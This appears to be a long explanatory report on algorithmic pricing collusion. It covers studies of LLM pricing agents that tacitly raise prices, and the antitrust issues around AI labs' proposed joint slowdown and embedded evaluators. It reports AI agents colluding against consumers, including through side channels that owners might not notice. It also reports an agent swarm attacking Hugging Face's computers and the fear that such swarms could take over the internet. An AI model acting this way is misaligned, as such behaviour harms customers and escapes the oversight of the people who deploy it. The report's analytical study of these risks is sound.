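The main evidence from a real market comes from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a study of German petrol stations by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, which first appeared in 2020. As Klein explains, they had no list of stations that used pricing software, so they estimated which stations had adopted it and when by looking for changes in how each station set its prices between 2016 and 2019. They also corrected for the possibility that whatever led a station to adopt the software also affected its margins.

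Adoption raised margins only at stations with competitors nearby. In areas with exactly two stations, margins did not change if one adopted the software, but rose by 28% on average if both did. If the software had only improved each station's own forecasts or cut its costs, stations without competitors should have benefited as well.

The increase was gradual, which fits programs that slowly learn to coordinate. But the study doesn't examine how the software works, and a change in a station's pricing shows only that it probably started using a program, not who supplied it. Two neighbouring stations may have bought from the same supplier, such as a2i Systems, which sells fuel-pricing software. The supplier could then have raised both stations' prices by design, or used one station's data to advise the other. Margins would also rise gradually if the supplier kept improving its product, or if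 managers took time to trust it. Or the software may have matched price cuts quickly, like the hotel program, without learning anything.

This is also a problem for Harrington's test, which treats a rise in users' prices with adoption as a sign that they agreed to adopt the software. Q-learning programs bought from different suppliers could produce the same rise if they learned to coordinate by themselves. The German results therefore fit his explanation and Calvano's equally well. To choose between them, an economist would need to know each station's software supplier and compare neighbouring stations that share a supplier with those that do not.

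### What a hub could add

Pricing programs can reach high prices without a hub, so high prices among a hub's clients don't by themselves show that the hub caused them. The right comparison is between those prices and what the same firms would charge if each used a separate program.

The experiments suggest how a shared supplier might make coordination easier. Programs trained separately coordinate badly at first, but a supplier could train its clients' programs together before delivering them. The published version of *Artificial Collusion* notes that competitors in the experiments use the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same moment. It suggests that real firms would need an explicit cartel agreement to synchronise so closely. A supplier that sold every client the same product with the same default settings could produce much of this synchronisation through ordinary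 sales. None of these experiments tested such a supplier, so this remains a guess.

Calder-Wang and Kim's study of rents comes closer to the comparison needed. Landlords in the study charged more where many others used the same program, but not significantly more where many used the other program. If separate programs had been learning to coordinate with each other, rents should probably have been higher there too.

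## Does it matter if rivals use the same AI model?

Two competing shops can ask the same language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, what to charge, without either knowing that the other does so. The model could bring their prices into line even if the arrangement looks as innocent as the hotel licences in *Gibson*, with the developer pooling no sales figures and recommending no common price. Its training may have given it a tendency to favour high prices, which then affects every client. It may also give similar answers to similar questions, so that both shops arrive at the same price. And if the developer retrains it on clients' results, one shop's results can influence the advice to the other, which amounts to pooling their data slowly.

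As with other hubs, the right comparison is with what the same shops would charge if each used a different model.

### Two copies of GPT-4

The best-known experiment is in Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer's *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, last revised August 2026). Two copies of GPT-4 set prices for rival sellers in the simulated market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learning, where the competitive price is $1.47 and the monopoly price about $1.93. Before choosing each price, a copy received its seller's cost, sales and profits, both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods, and its own notes from the previous period. The copies could not exchange messages, and they were not told how demand worked or that the rival was a program.

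The researchers compared two prompts, or sets of instructions. Both asked the copy to seek the highest long-run profit and experiment with many pricing strategies. The "profit prompt" added that the copy should not "take actions which undermine profitability". The "undercutting prompt" allowed risky experiments and mentioned that a seller who charges less than its competitor usually sells more. They tested each prompt in 21 runs of 300 periods.

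Prices over the last 50 periods averaged $1.69 with the undercutting prompt and were significantly higher with the profit prompt, in some runs above $1.93. Joint profits with the profit prompt came close to the monopoly level. The undercutting prompt gave GPT-4 no new information, because copies with the profit prompt also answered, when asked, that lower prices sell more. Rewriting the undercutting prompt to say that profit now is better than profit later hardly changed the average price, although by the cartel formula high prices should be harder to sustain when sellers care less about the future.

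GPT-4 reached high prices within 300 periods, while the Q-learning programs took about 850,000 to finish learning. For a shop that reprices daily, 300 periods is about ten months. Slow learning is therefore a much weaker reason to dismiss the danger than it was for Q-learning.

The copies' notes may help explain why prices stayed high. Of the 88,419 sentences in their plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those seemed to be about avoiding one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to early periods of finished runs, replaced a copy's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and asked the copy for a new price. On average, the new price was 4 cents higher than the original. Replacing the notes with sentences about undercutting lowered the price by about 4 cents. Both tests removed the copy's other notes, so their removal can't explain why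 prices moved in opposite directions.

Concern about price wars therefore did raise prices, but it probably explains only part of the result, since even the undercutting prompt led to prices about 22 cents above the competitive level. The copies also did little to punish price cuts. After a rival cut its price by 10 cents, a copy with the profit prompt cut its own by about 1 cent in the next period, and a copy with the undercutting prompt by a fifth of a cent. Fish and colleagues see this as consistent with rewards and punishments, but the punishment is very mild. Suppose both sellers charge $1.93 and earn $337 a period, as in the earlier example with 1,000 customers. If one permanently drops its price to $1.66 and the other responds at the average rate for the profit prompt, the other's price eventually falls by about 5 cents. The first seller then earns about $393 a period, so undercutting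 is profitable. A cut that large might provoke a harsher response than the average suggests. Still, the high prices seem to come more from habit than from the threat of punishment, much as the later tests suggested for Q-learning.

### Newer models

Fish and colleagues repeated the test with the profit prompt in February 2026, using the much more capable GPT-5.2, and the average price was $1.79. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, found a weaker effect with DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the profit prompt but in only 29% with the undercutting prompt.

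*Sticky Collusion* (2026) reports a small pilot with GPT-6-Luna in which collusion formed within 23 periods in three of five markets. In the other two, prices stayed above the monopoly level, so even a cartel would have earned more by charging less. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez tested Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-Chat V3 and GPT-5.4 mini, and found that GPT-5.4 mini kept prices above the competitive level under every form of oversight they tried. Lee and Park compared nine models in *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) and found that some were more collusive than others.

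Models also differ in other kinds of market. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), where buyers and sellers both name prices, GPT-4.1 colluded more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Sellers that colluded more often made less money overall.

Some evidence suggests that better models compete harder. Keystone, an economics consultancy, found that OpenAI's o3-mini reached the competitive price within 500 to 700 periods, while the older GPT-4o took longer and sometimes had not reached it after 3,000. Keystone suggested that smarter models adjust to their rivals faster. The GPT-5.2 result is evidence against this as a general rule, though that test's 300 periods may have been too few for prices to fall.

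### Which differences between sellers matter?

An experiment that gives both sellers the same model can't show what difference sharing it makes. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested what happens when the sellers differ. Most of their sellers used DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download. They made sellers patient or short-sighted by prompting them to maximise profit over longer or shorter periods, and they varied how much of their competitors' price history the sellers could see.

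| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more price data than the other | 7% |
| One patient seller and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One patient seller and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
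| Three patient sellers | 36% |
| Four patient sellers | 11% |
| Five patient sellers | 3% |

Differences in patience, data or type of program weakened collusion, but a difference in size between two language models did not. The larger model (32 billion parameters) set a high price and the smaller one (14 billion) followed, although prices took longer to settle. Prices rose further with three sellers than with two, but the effect almost disappeared with five.

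Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, instead varied which company had made the model. Four sellers used the cheapest versions of Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek, with reasoning off or at its minimum and a shortened version of Fish and colleagues' profit prompt. Lee tested 11 kinds of market: four with all sellers on the same model, six with two sellers on each of two models, and one with all four models. Each kind had 20 runs of 200 periods. With four sellers, the competitive price is $1.33 and the monopoly price is $2.05.

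When all four sellers used Claude, they obtained 79% of the extra profit available from perfect collusion. The figure was 72% for Gemini, 24% for DeepSeek and zero for GPT, whose prices drifted above the monopoly level and never settled. Overall, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than single-model ones. Two-model markets with Gemini were more collusive than expected from the same models' single-model markets, because Gemini opened at the highest price and the others followed. Those with Claude were less collusive than expected, because Claude opened lower and followed its rivals down. Only the market with all four models was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

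The seller that raised the price did not gain the most from the increase. In mixed markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Once prices had settled, the others charged a few cents less than Gemini, which responded to a new undercut only about one time in five. Fish and colleagues saw something similar when they gave one copy of GPT-4 the profit prompt and the other the undercutting prompt. The copy with the profit prompt charged more but earned less than its rival.

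The two studies don't conflict, because they mostly varied different things. Keppo and colleagues changed what the sellers aimed for, what they could see and what kind of program they used. Lee kept these the same and changed the model's developer. Keppo's closest comparison to Lee's paired a larger model with a smaller one, and prices stayed high there too. Lee also describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which pairs of models from different developers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

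The results are harder to reconcile on how the number of sellers affects collusion. Four copies of DeepSeek-R1 raised prices by only 11% in Keppo's market, yet four copies of Claude or Gemini got more than 70% of the extra profit in Lee's. Since Lee's DeepSeek sellers also did poorly, collusion among four sellers may be difficult for DeepSeek's models in particular. If so, a market with four sellers is more vulnerable to collusion than Keppo's figures suggest.

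### The same model in different software

Shops usually use a model through software that controls what information the model gets, how often, and in what form it must reply. Bichler and colleagues found that these choices can matter as much as the model. They studied sellers of identical goods, where most standard learning methods end up near the competitive price. Language models that read the full history of both sellers' prices and named one price every period kept prices high. Models that received a summary of their own profits every 25 periods, and replied with a probability for each possible price, moved towards the competitive level when they faced each other.

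The summary, the form of the reply and the longer gap between decisions all changed together, so any of them could explain the difference. Bichler and colleagues think the full price history makes a high price easy to recognise and maintain. They think the other arrangement turns pricing into a search, in which a failed attempt at a high price pushes later prices down.

In another test, a model with the full price history competed against one that could not see its rival's prices. The first set a high price, and the second learned to charge slightly less. Occasionally the first either returned to the highest allowed price or briefly cut its price to win customers. Prices kept moving, but both sellers could still charge more than their costs. Whether two shops that share a model compete may therefore depend on the software around it, and an inspector who looked only at the model and the prompt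 could miss the reason.

### Similar answers to similar questions

The cartel formula doesn't determine which high price the sellers settle on. A shared model could do this if each seller asked roughly the same question and received roughly the same answer. But sellers who can see one another's prices may not need this help. In Lee's experiment, mixtures of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek settled on stable prices as reliably as markets with only one of them. In an auction market described in *Sticky Collusion*, researchers erased the sellers' memories and messages, and the sellers matched the old price by reading the public record of trades. (That was an easy test, because no seller in that market could gain by undercutting.)

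Similar answers would probably matter more where prices are secret. Two contractors bidding for the same road repair might ask one model for a bid and both get $100,000, even though neither could see the other's price. None of these experiments tested sealed bids like these.

Sharing a model can also reduce competition when firms set a separate price for each customer. Suppose a customer would pay $60 and two firms each try to predict this. If their programs make unrelated errors, one firm may guess $50 and offer a bargain, but programs that come from the same model are more likely to guess high together. In the market modeled in *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing*, consumers are worse off when the firms' predictions are more alike. Each firm in that market also has a stronger incentive to accept less accurate predictions in return for coordination when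 consumers are more sensitive to price.

Sellers can also lose from being too similar. The two sellers in the park earn more if one brings ice cream and the other umbrellas, but two copies of a model with the same prompt may both bring ice cream. *The Symmetry Trap* proves that, in symmetric games where each side does better by doing something different from the other, learning programs with identical starting points end up choosing at random, so they often make the same choice. Many cartels divide up customers or territories, and a shared model might make that harder to arrange without communication.

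### Retraining on clients' results

*LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) presents the most developed theory of a shared model as a hub. Cao and Hu assume that two sellers ask the same model whether to charge a high or a low price and always follow its recommendation. With one set of their numbers, scaled to dollars, the sellers earn the following.

| First seller's price | Second seller's price | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit |
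|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | $300 | $300 |
| High | Low | $150 | $350 |
| Low | Low | $200 | $200 |

A seller earns $50 more by charging the low price, whatever its rival does. Two independent sellers would therefore both charge the low price and earn $200 each.

Two probabilities describe the model. The first, θ, is the probability that it leans towards the high price in a given round, and the lean is the same for both sellers. The second, ρ, is the probability that the advice to each seller follows the lean, and it ranges from 0.5 to 1. Sellers that want consistent answers usually turn down the model's randomness, which raises ρ.

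From time to time the developer retrains the model. If sellers earned more on average after high-price advice than after low-price advice, θ goes up, and otherwise it goes down. Let m be the chance that both sellers receive the same advice:

m = ρ² + (1 − ρ)².

When θ is one half, a seller earns 300m + 150(1 − m) on average after high-price advice and 200m + 350(1 − m) after low-price advice. The high price comes out ahead if m is greater than 2/3. In general, if two sellers with high prices earn r times as much as two with low prices, the condition is m > 1/r, which is the same as

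ρ > [1 + √((2 − r)/r)] / 2.

With r at 1.5, the threshold for ρ is about 0.789. Below it, retraining always leads to low prices. Above it, the result depends on where θ, the model's tendency towards high prices, starts. If ρ is 0.85 and θ starts above about 0.15, retraining moves θ to 0.85, and each seller then gets high-price advice about 74% of the time. If θ starts below 0.15, the model loses that tendency altogether. Because the sellers sometimes charge the low price, the pattern is hard to detect.

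A single seller would still gain $50 by ignoring high-price advice. Following the advice can be mistaken for the more profitable choice because a seller that receives it usually has a rival that received it too. Calder-Wang and Kim warned of a similar mistake in rent software.

If a model starts above the lower limit, retraining it less often makes collusion more likely, because a large batch of data contains less random noise that could push the model back to low prices. In Cao and Hu's simulations, with ρ at 0.85 and θ starting at one half, 15% of runs ended in collusion when the developer retrained after every round, and all of them did when it retrained after every 64 rounds. They point out that major developers usually release big updates only every 6 to 12 months. A loop like this could run on year-old data, which RealPage may still use for training under its settlement.

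The theory depends on assumptions that may not hold. The developer has to learn what each client charged and earned, or at least infer it from whether clients kept following the advice, and then adjust the model. Cao and Hu cite companies that collect users' conversations for training by default, but this does not show that any company trains a general-purpose model to raise its clients' profits. The sellers in their theory also ask for advice without giving the model any history. Real shops would supply different costs and past sales, so they would receive less similar advice. Prices also rose in Fish and colleagues' experiments, but the developers did not train on those queries, so this mechanism cannot explain the rise.

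In June 2026, Cao and Hu revised the paper and renamed it *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*. They added to the abstract that using different AI providers makes the market more competitive. Lee found that mixed markets are about as collusive as single-model ones, but the models in that experiment weren't retrained, so the finding doesn't refute Cao and Hu's claim. Together, the two results suggest that a mix of providers would help against the retraining loop but might do little about high prices that arise when models react to each other's prices.

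### What does sharing add?

The experiments so far give little reason to think that two copies of one model collude more than two different models with similar tendencies. Sharing a model matters mainly because it makes the whole market depend on that model's tendency. In Lee's experiment, four sellers that all used Claude earned most of the monopoly profit, while four that all used GPT earned no more than they would have under competition. When rivals use many models, no single developer's training decisions determine the outcome for all of them.

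An update to a shared model also reaches all its users at once. If a developer released a version with a stronger tendency towards high prices, its clients, like a hub's, could all raise prices in the same week without any of them having to go first. None of these studies tested an update in the middle of a run, so how much this would matter is unknown.

Sellers also have a reason not to stay with a high-price model. In Lee's mixed markets, sellers using DeepSeek earned more than those using Gemini, so a seller among Gemini users might profit by switching to DeepSeek. If they all switched, they would be in the DeepSeek market and earn only 24% of the extra profit. Harrington identified the same problem for developers of pricing software. But Lee tested only even splits, so it is unclear whether a single seller would gain by switching.

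### From simulated shops to real ones

The simulated markets have a few sellers with fixed costs, usually visible prices, no new competitors and no managers who can step in. Prices stayed high when Fish and colleagues made demand vary at random or gave one seller a better product. But real competitors also differ in patience, data and software, often all at once, and Keppo and colleagues found that each of these differences alone weakens collusion. Most of the AI models were also cheap or old by the standards of late 2026. The simulations therefore probably exaggerate how far prices would rise in an ordinary market with many different sellers. They are a better guide to a market with two or three similar sellers that reprice often and can see each other's prices, such as neighbouring petrol stations.

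The experiments may understate the danger in one respect, because the sellers could not talk to each other. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs in which language models had other ways to communicate and used them to collude. A shop owner might not notice such collusion. When the researchers asked GPT-4 whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered that it would not.

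Firms have begun using language models to set prices, but too recently for economists to have much data. Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu already uses one to recommend prices to sellers, but it would be a poor place to look for tacit collusion because someone who sells one used bicycle has no future profit to protect. A better test would follow Calder-Wang and Kim's study of rents and check whether shops charge more where their rivals use the same model than where rivals use a different one.

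## Could a common evaluator of rival AI labs become a hub?

The intermediaries described so far recommend prices to competitors. Rival AI labs may soon share one that checks how fast they develop new models. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the leading labs to slow down together and let outside evaluators confirm that they had. If several labs agreed to a slower pace, an evaluator with staff in all of them could assure each lab that its rivals were keeping to the agreement, which is part of what AC-Treuhand did for chemical makers.

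### The call to slow down

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. First, AI systems have begun to help build their successors, and he thinks this has drastically sped up progress since the summer. Second, during a test in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

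He wanted labs to take long enough to make each model safe, but he did not ask anyone to stop training models. He proposed three steps. First, each lab would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to its internal systems. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

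The agreement among labs is the part that resembles a cartel. In an example from Holland & Knight, if a model could exploit software vulnerabilities by itself at a certain success rate, the agreement might require its developer to pass agreed safety checks before developing or releasing it further. The labs could also limit the computing power they use for training, or their use of AI to improve AI.

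Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and promised to admit embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right". He later said that research was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also responded favourably. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

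Amodei knew that such an agreement might break antitrust law. He asked the government to mediate between the labs or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed federal safety rules but wrote that "we do not believe we need to wait for an antitrust exemption" before starting work. AI companies nevertheless asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

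### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, six days after the essay appeared, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. According to Scripps News, they claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, and that subscribers get less for their money as a result. The plaintiffs object to competitors deciding "among themselves that competition is too dangerous", in the words of the complaint quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They don't object if a company slows down by itself, or if the companies ask the government for regulation or an exemption.

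They cite mostly public evidence. They treat Amodei's essay and his rivals' replies as an agreement, and trace it to a statement that senior lab employees signed in July. The statement is apparently the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to help build the tools for a verifiable slowdown. Notebookcheck counted 1,293 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist.

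Justice Stone's sentence in *Interstate Circuit* helps the plaintiffs. Amodei's essay asking rivals to slow down together is clearly an invitation to concerted action, and the replies look like acceptance. But it is hard to say what the rivals accepted. O'Donnell made two specific demands in his letter to the film distributors, and they imposed both. The most specific promise in the replies to Amodei was Altman's promise to admit evaluators, which a lab can do alone and without slowing anything.

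The plaintiffs would also have to show that the companies slowed down. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay and two more models on November 9. It did postpone the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, but presented the delay as its own decision.

If several labs slow down at about the same time, their case for coordination could be used as evidence against them. The employees who signed the July letter acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. That pressure makes slowing down alone against a lab's interest, and in antitrust law, conduct against self-interest is a plus factor. A plaintiff could argue that no lab would have slowed without some assurance about the others.

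Anthropic could reply that its own delay cost it little. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, although index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway.

The labs also have a plausible motive to slow down together. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that they lose money because they spend so much on racing one another, and that a joint slowdown would let them spend less without fear that a rival would overtake them. Subscribers would pay the same price for a weaker product. But the gain would last only if outsiders could not catch up, and the same article describes free Chinese models as serious competition for Anthropic and OpenAI. Four labs that slowed down while those developers kept going would risk losing customers to them, like a cement cartel that can't keep out imports.

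### Does slowing down need a waiver?

Some cooperation on safety is unlikely to cause legal trouble. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in a joint statement that companies could usually share technical information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. Labs that warn one another about a flaw in their models, or a new way of misusing them, would be doing something similar. But Mondaq points out that the statement does not settle whether competitors may coordinate their release dates or pace of development, because such plans affect what they sell and when.

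Holland & Knight thinks a court could treat a pacing agreement as a restriction of output. If the court decided that the agreement had no other purpose, it would hold the agreement illegal per se, and the labs' concern for safety would probably not excuse it. The firm expects a court to take a very different view of an agreement to invest jointly in safety research that lets each lab choose its own timetable.

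An older case also suggests that good intentions may not count. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering endangered the public. The Supreme Court rejected the defence. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the ruling may prevent agencies and courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition.

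Amodei wants the labs to begin before Congress acts, because legislation takes time and AI is advancing quickly. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, replied on September 15 that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect established labs from new competitors. His predecessor Lina Khan said that existing laws already deal with dangerous or defective products. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, argued that AI companies can make safe products without coordinating, and that they need no exemption for legitimate safety work because the law does not forbid it. Stanley Woodward, who now runs the division, also thought existing law was adequate but offered to meet with any lab that had a concern, and the department is reportedly considering new guidance. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in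 which he would agree to an exemption.

These officials mostly address a different worry from Amodei's. Khan and Kanter are right that a lab can test its own model carefully and warn others about what it finds. Amodei worries that a lab that takes longer may lose customers to one that doesn't, so each moves faster than it would like. Existing product law doesn't obviously solve that problem. Regulation could, without any private agreement, and some of Amodei's critics would also look there for a solution. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial pressure makes harm from AI more likely, but he doubts that the industry should regulate itself and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose a structure for safety talks in the meantime.

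Other researchers take the legal obstacle more seriously. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argued that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter labs from clearly beneficial cooperation, and that US policy could allow it without giving up the core principles of competition law. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) considered Anthropic's suggestion of a coordinated, verified pause and warned that antitrust law might prevent it.

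Most experts in the Chamber of Commerce's November 2026 survey opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would help. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. At least one would accept an exemption, because explicit coordination without one could become a slippery slope.

Guidance describes how an agency intends to use its own powers. A judge may find it persuasive, but it can't stop subscribers or state governments from suing the labs. An agency also can't create a new exemption from a statute by itself, so a waiver that protects a pacing agreement from private lawsuits would probably have to come from Congress.

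### The evaluators now at work

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, company laptops, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on AI risk, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

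METR may publish its findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted text. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's permission to publish. Anthropic plans an intermediate level of access that would let an evaluator see more information and publish without permission, subject to redactions. The company is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and was in talks with Hugging Face.

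The labs gave up control over publication only recently. As late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish, according to people who spoke to Reuters for a report in The Indian Express. By October 8, Anthropic's position in some of the talks had apparently softened. Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it did not seek to approve the full text of reports, although it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it has made major redactions. OpenAI has also promised to admit embedded evaluators.

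METR has already worked inside both companies. With Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, it spent six days at OpenAI over three visits to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. According to *The “Safety” Cartel*, in the newsletter aicentral, the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute had completed more than 40 evaluations of advanced models by July 2026, many before release. More evaluators will probably end up with several clients. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page White House accord in late September that calls for independent evaluation, and few organisations have the skills to provide it. The accord contains no rules on how to conduct the evaluations.

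Both labs worry that an evaluator's staff could carry trade secrets to a competitor. One idea under discussion in October was to prevent evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Another was to have lab employees watch the evaluators work.

### What a shared evaluator could do for a cartel

An embedded evaluator can learn more about a lab's plans than AC-Treuhand learned from auditing sales figures. Anthropic's published exclusions cover the architecture of its models, but not the date of a training run, the computing power it uses or the planned release. METR may not see all of these. But Amodei wants evaluators to assess how labs train their models as well as the finished models, and they could hardly do that without knowing what a lab is training and when. This may be some of the nonpublic data about a lab that a competitor would value most.

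The labs have a strong reason to keep such data from each other. A leading lab gains nothing when a rival learns how it got ahead, whereas a landlord may gain when its neighbours' software has data on its rents. An evaluator is therefore less likely to pass on detailed plans with its clients' approval, but this doesn't make collusion unlikely. The European plasterboard makers ran a cartel without seeing one another's individual figures. To maintain a joint slowdown, each lab needs to know only whether the others are complying.

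Suppose several labs have secretly agreed to slow down, and each earns $100 million a month while all of them comply. A lab that cheats by training a better model can earn $300 million a month from the day it releases the model until its rivals catch up. After that the agreement is dead, and every lab earns $80 million a month. If the rivals start racing as soon as they discover the cheating, the cheat's lead lasts for as long as it kept its secret. With a discount factor of 0.98 a month, a lead of T months is worth as much to the cheat, from the day of release, as a steady monthly income of

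300(1 − 0.98ᵀ) + 80 × 0.98ᵀ

million dollars. If the rivals find out only when the model appears, six months after the cheat started work on it, this comes to about $105 million, so cheating pays. If an evaluator reports the extra training within a month, it comes to about $84 million, and the lab does better to comply. With these invented figures, the agreement survives if the labs discover cheating within four months, but not if they take five.

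Without an evaluator, outsiders can't check such promises. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for training its next model or will see the day that training begins. Outsiders also can't check whether Anthropic follows a rule it adopted in November, which requires it to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. A rival that promised the same in return would have to take Anthropic's word, which is a weak basis for either a cartel or a safety agreement.

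The American Conservative compares embedded evaluators to the publication of railway rates in the United States. It argues that railway cartels lobbied for public rates because publication would stop members from winning customers with secret discounts. The comparison works well for catching cheats but less well for the purpose of the rule, because a lab that secretly skips its safety checks might endanger people, whereas secret rail discounts did not.

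Evaluators may also miss things. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. OpenAI had reason to cooperate in that investigation, but a lab that wanted to hide a training run could keep it off the systems its evaluators use.

The evaluator's income matters too. METR reportedly takes no money from AI companies. The American Conservative still questions its independence because, the magazine says, METR gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. The magazine also claims that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years, which is probably too much to be for evaluation alone. None of this gives either organisation a share of several labs' joint profit, as Bernheim and Whinston's agent had.

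Dependence on the labs is more likely to make an evaluator lenient, because labs choose their evaluators and can restrict their access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access has a downside. METR and Redwood said that nothing important to their conclusions was missing from the report on OpenAI, but they acknowledged that when making some decisions about drafting and redaction, they considered the risk that labs might stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. A lenient evaluator would be of little use to a cartel or to the public, because it might overlook cheating.

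Barring evaluators from working at two labs at once would make it harder for staff to pass one lab's plans to another, but it would do much less to prevent collusion. If METR reported publicly on Anthropic and a different organisation reported on OpenAI, each lab would still learn whether the other had kept to the agreed pace, which is the most useful information a hub could give a pacing cartel.

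### Whose rule is the evaluator checking?

Whether an evaluator helps a cartel depends mostly on who sets the rule it checks. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Supervisors also see the confidential records of competing firms, but they enforce public rules and answer to the government. Labs could be in the same position as banks if Congress acts. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), Amodei proposes a law that would require embedded evaluators and limit how fast labs can use AI to build its successors. The limit could be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a lab uses a powerful new model for that purpose, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. An evaluator that checked whether labs had waited would be checking compliance with a statute, and the labs would need no agreement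 among themselves.

Suppose instead that four labs privately agree to wait 60 days and hire an evaluator to make sure they all do. The agreement is the rim, and an evaluator that knows about it and reports breaches to the members does the same job as AC-Treuhand's auditors. A court might hold the evaluator liable, as courts held AC-Treuhand and Apple liable. The safety benefits might be as great as under the statute, but no legislature would have weighed them against the harm to customers, and the members could later extend the wait to 200 days because it suited them.

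Promises that each lab makes on its own are harder to classify. Anthropic's 14-day rule is a unilateral promise, and METR could check it without any antitrust problem. If OpenAI and Google then announced the same rule, and evaluators confirmed that all three were keeping it, the labs would have slowed down together without necessarily agreeing to anything. This could be tacit collusion, which is lawful in the United States, or three similar responses to the same danger.

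The legal risk of a promise could depend on its wording. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic's first pledge to slow down, from June 2026, applied only if every rival did the same. Such a condition may be the most sensible choice for a lab that fears being overtaken, but it also resembles the message that Toys "R" Us carried between toy makers, "I'll stop if they stop". Anthropic attached no such condition to the steps it announced in November, which makes them safer legally but less effective at restraining other labs.

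An evaluator could also end up coordinating when labs release their models. If labs agree to release a model only when an evaluator judges it safe, the evaluator's standards determine when every lab's products reach the market, and its mistakes or preferences affect all the labs at once. Competitors might also try to influence the evaluator. As aicentral points out, a company that helps set a safety threshold has some influence over when a rival's model can pass it.

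No court has decided whether an evaluator that serves rival AI labs can be the hub of a conspiracy. The subscribers' lawsuit may not settle the question, because it accuses four AI companies but no evaluator.

### An AI model as the inspector

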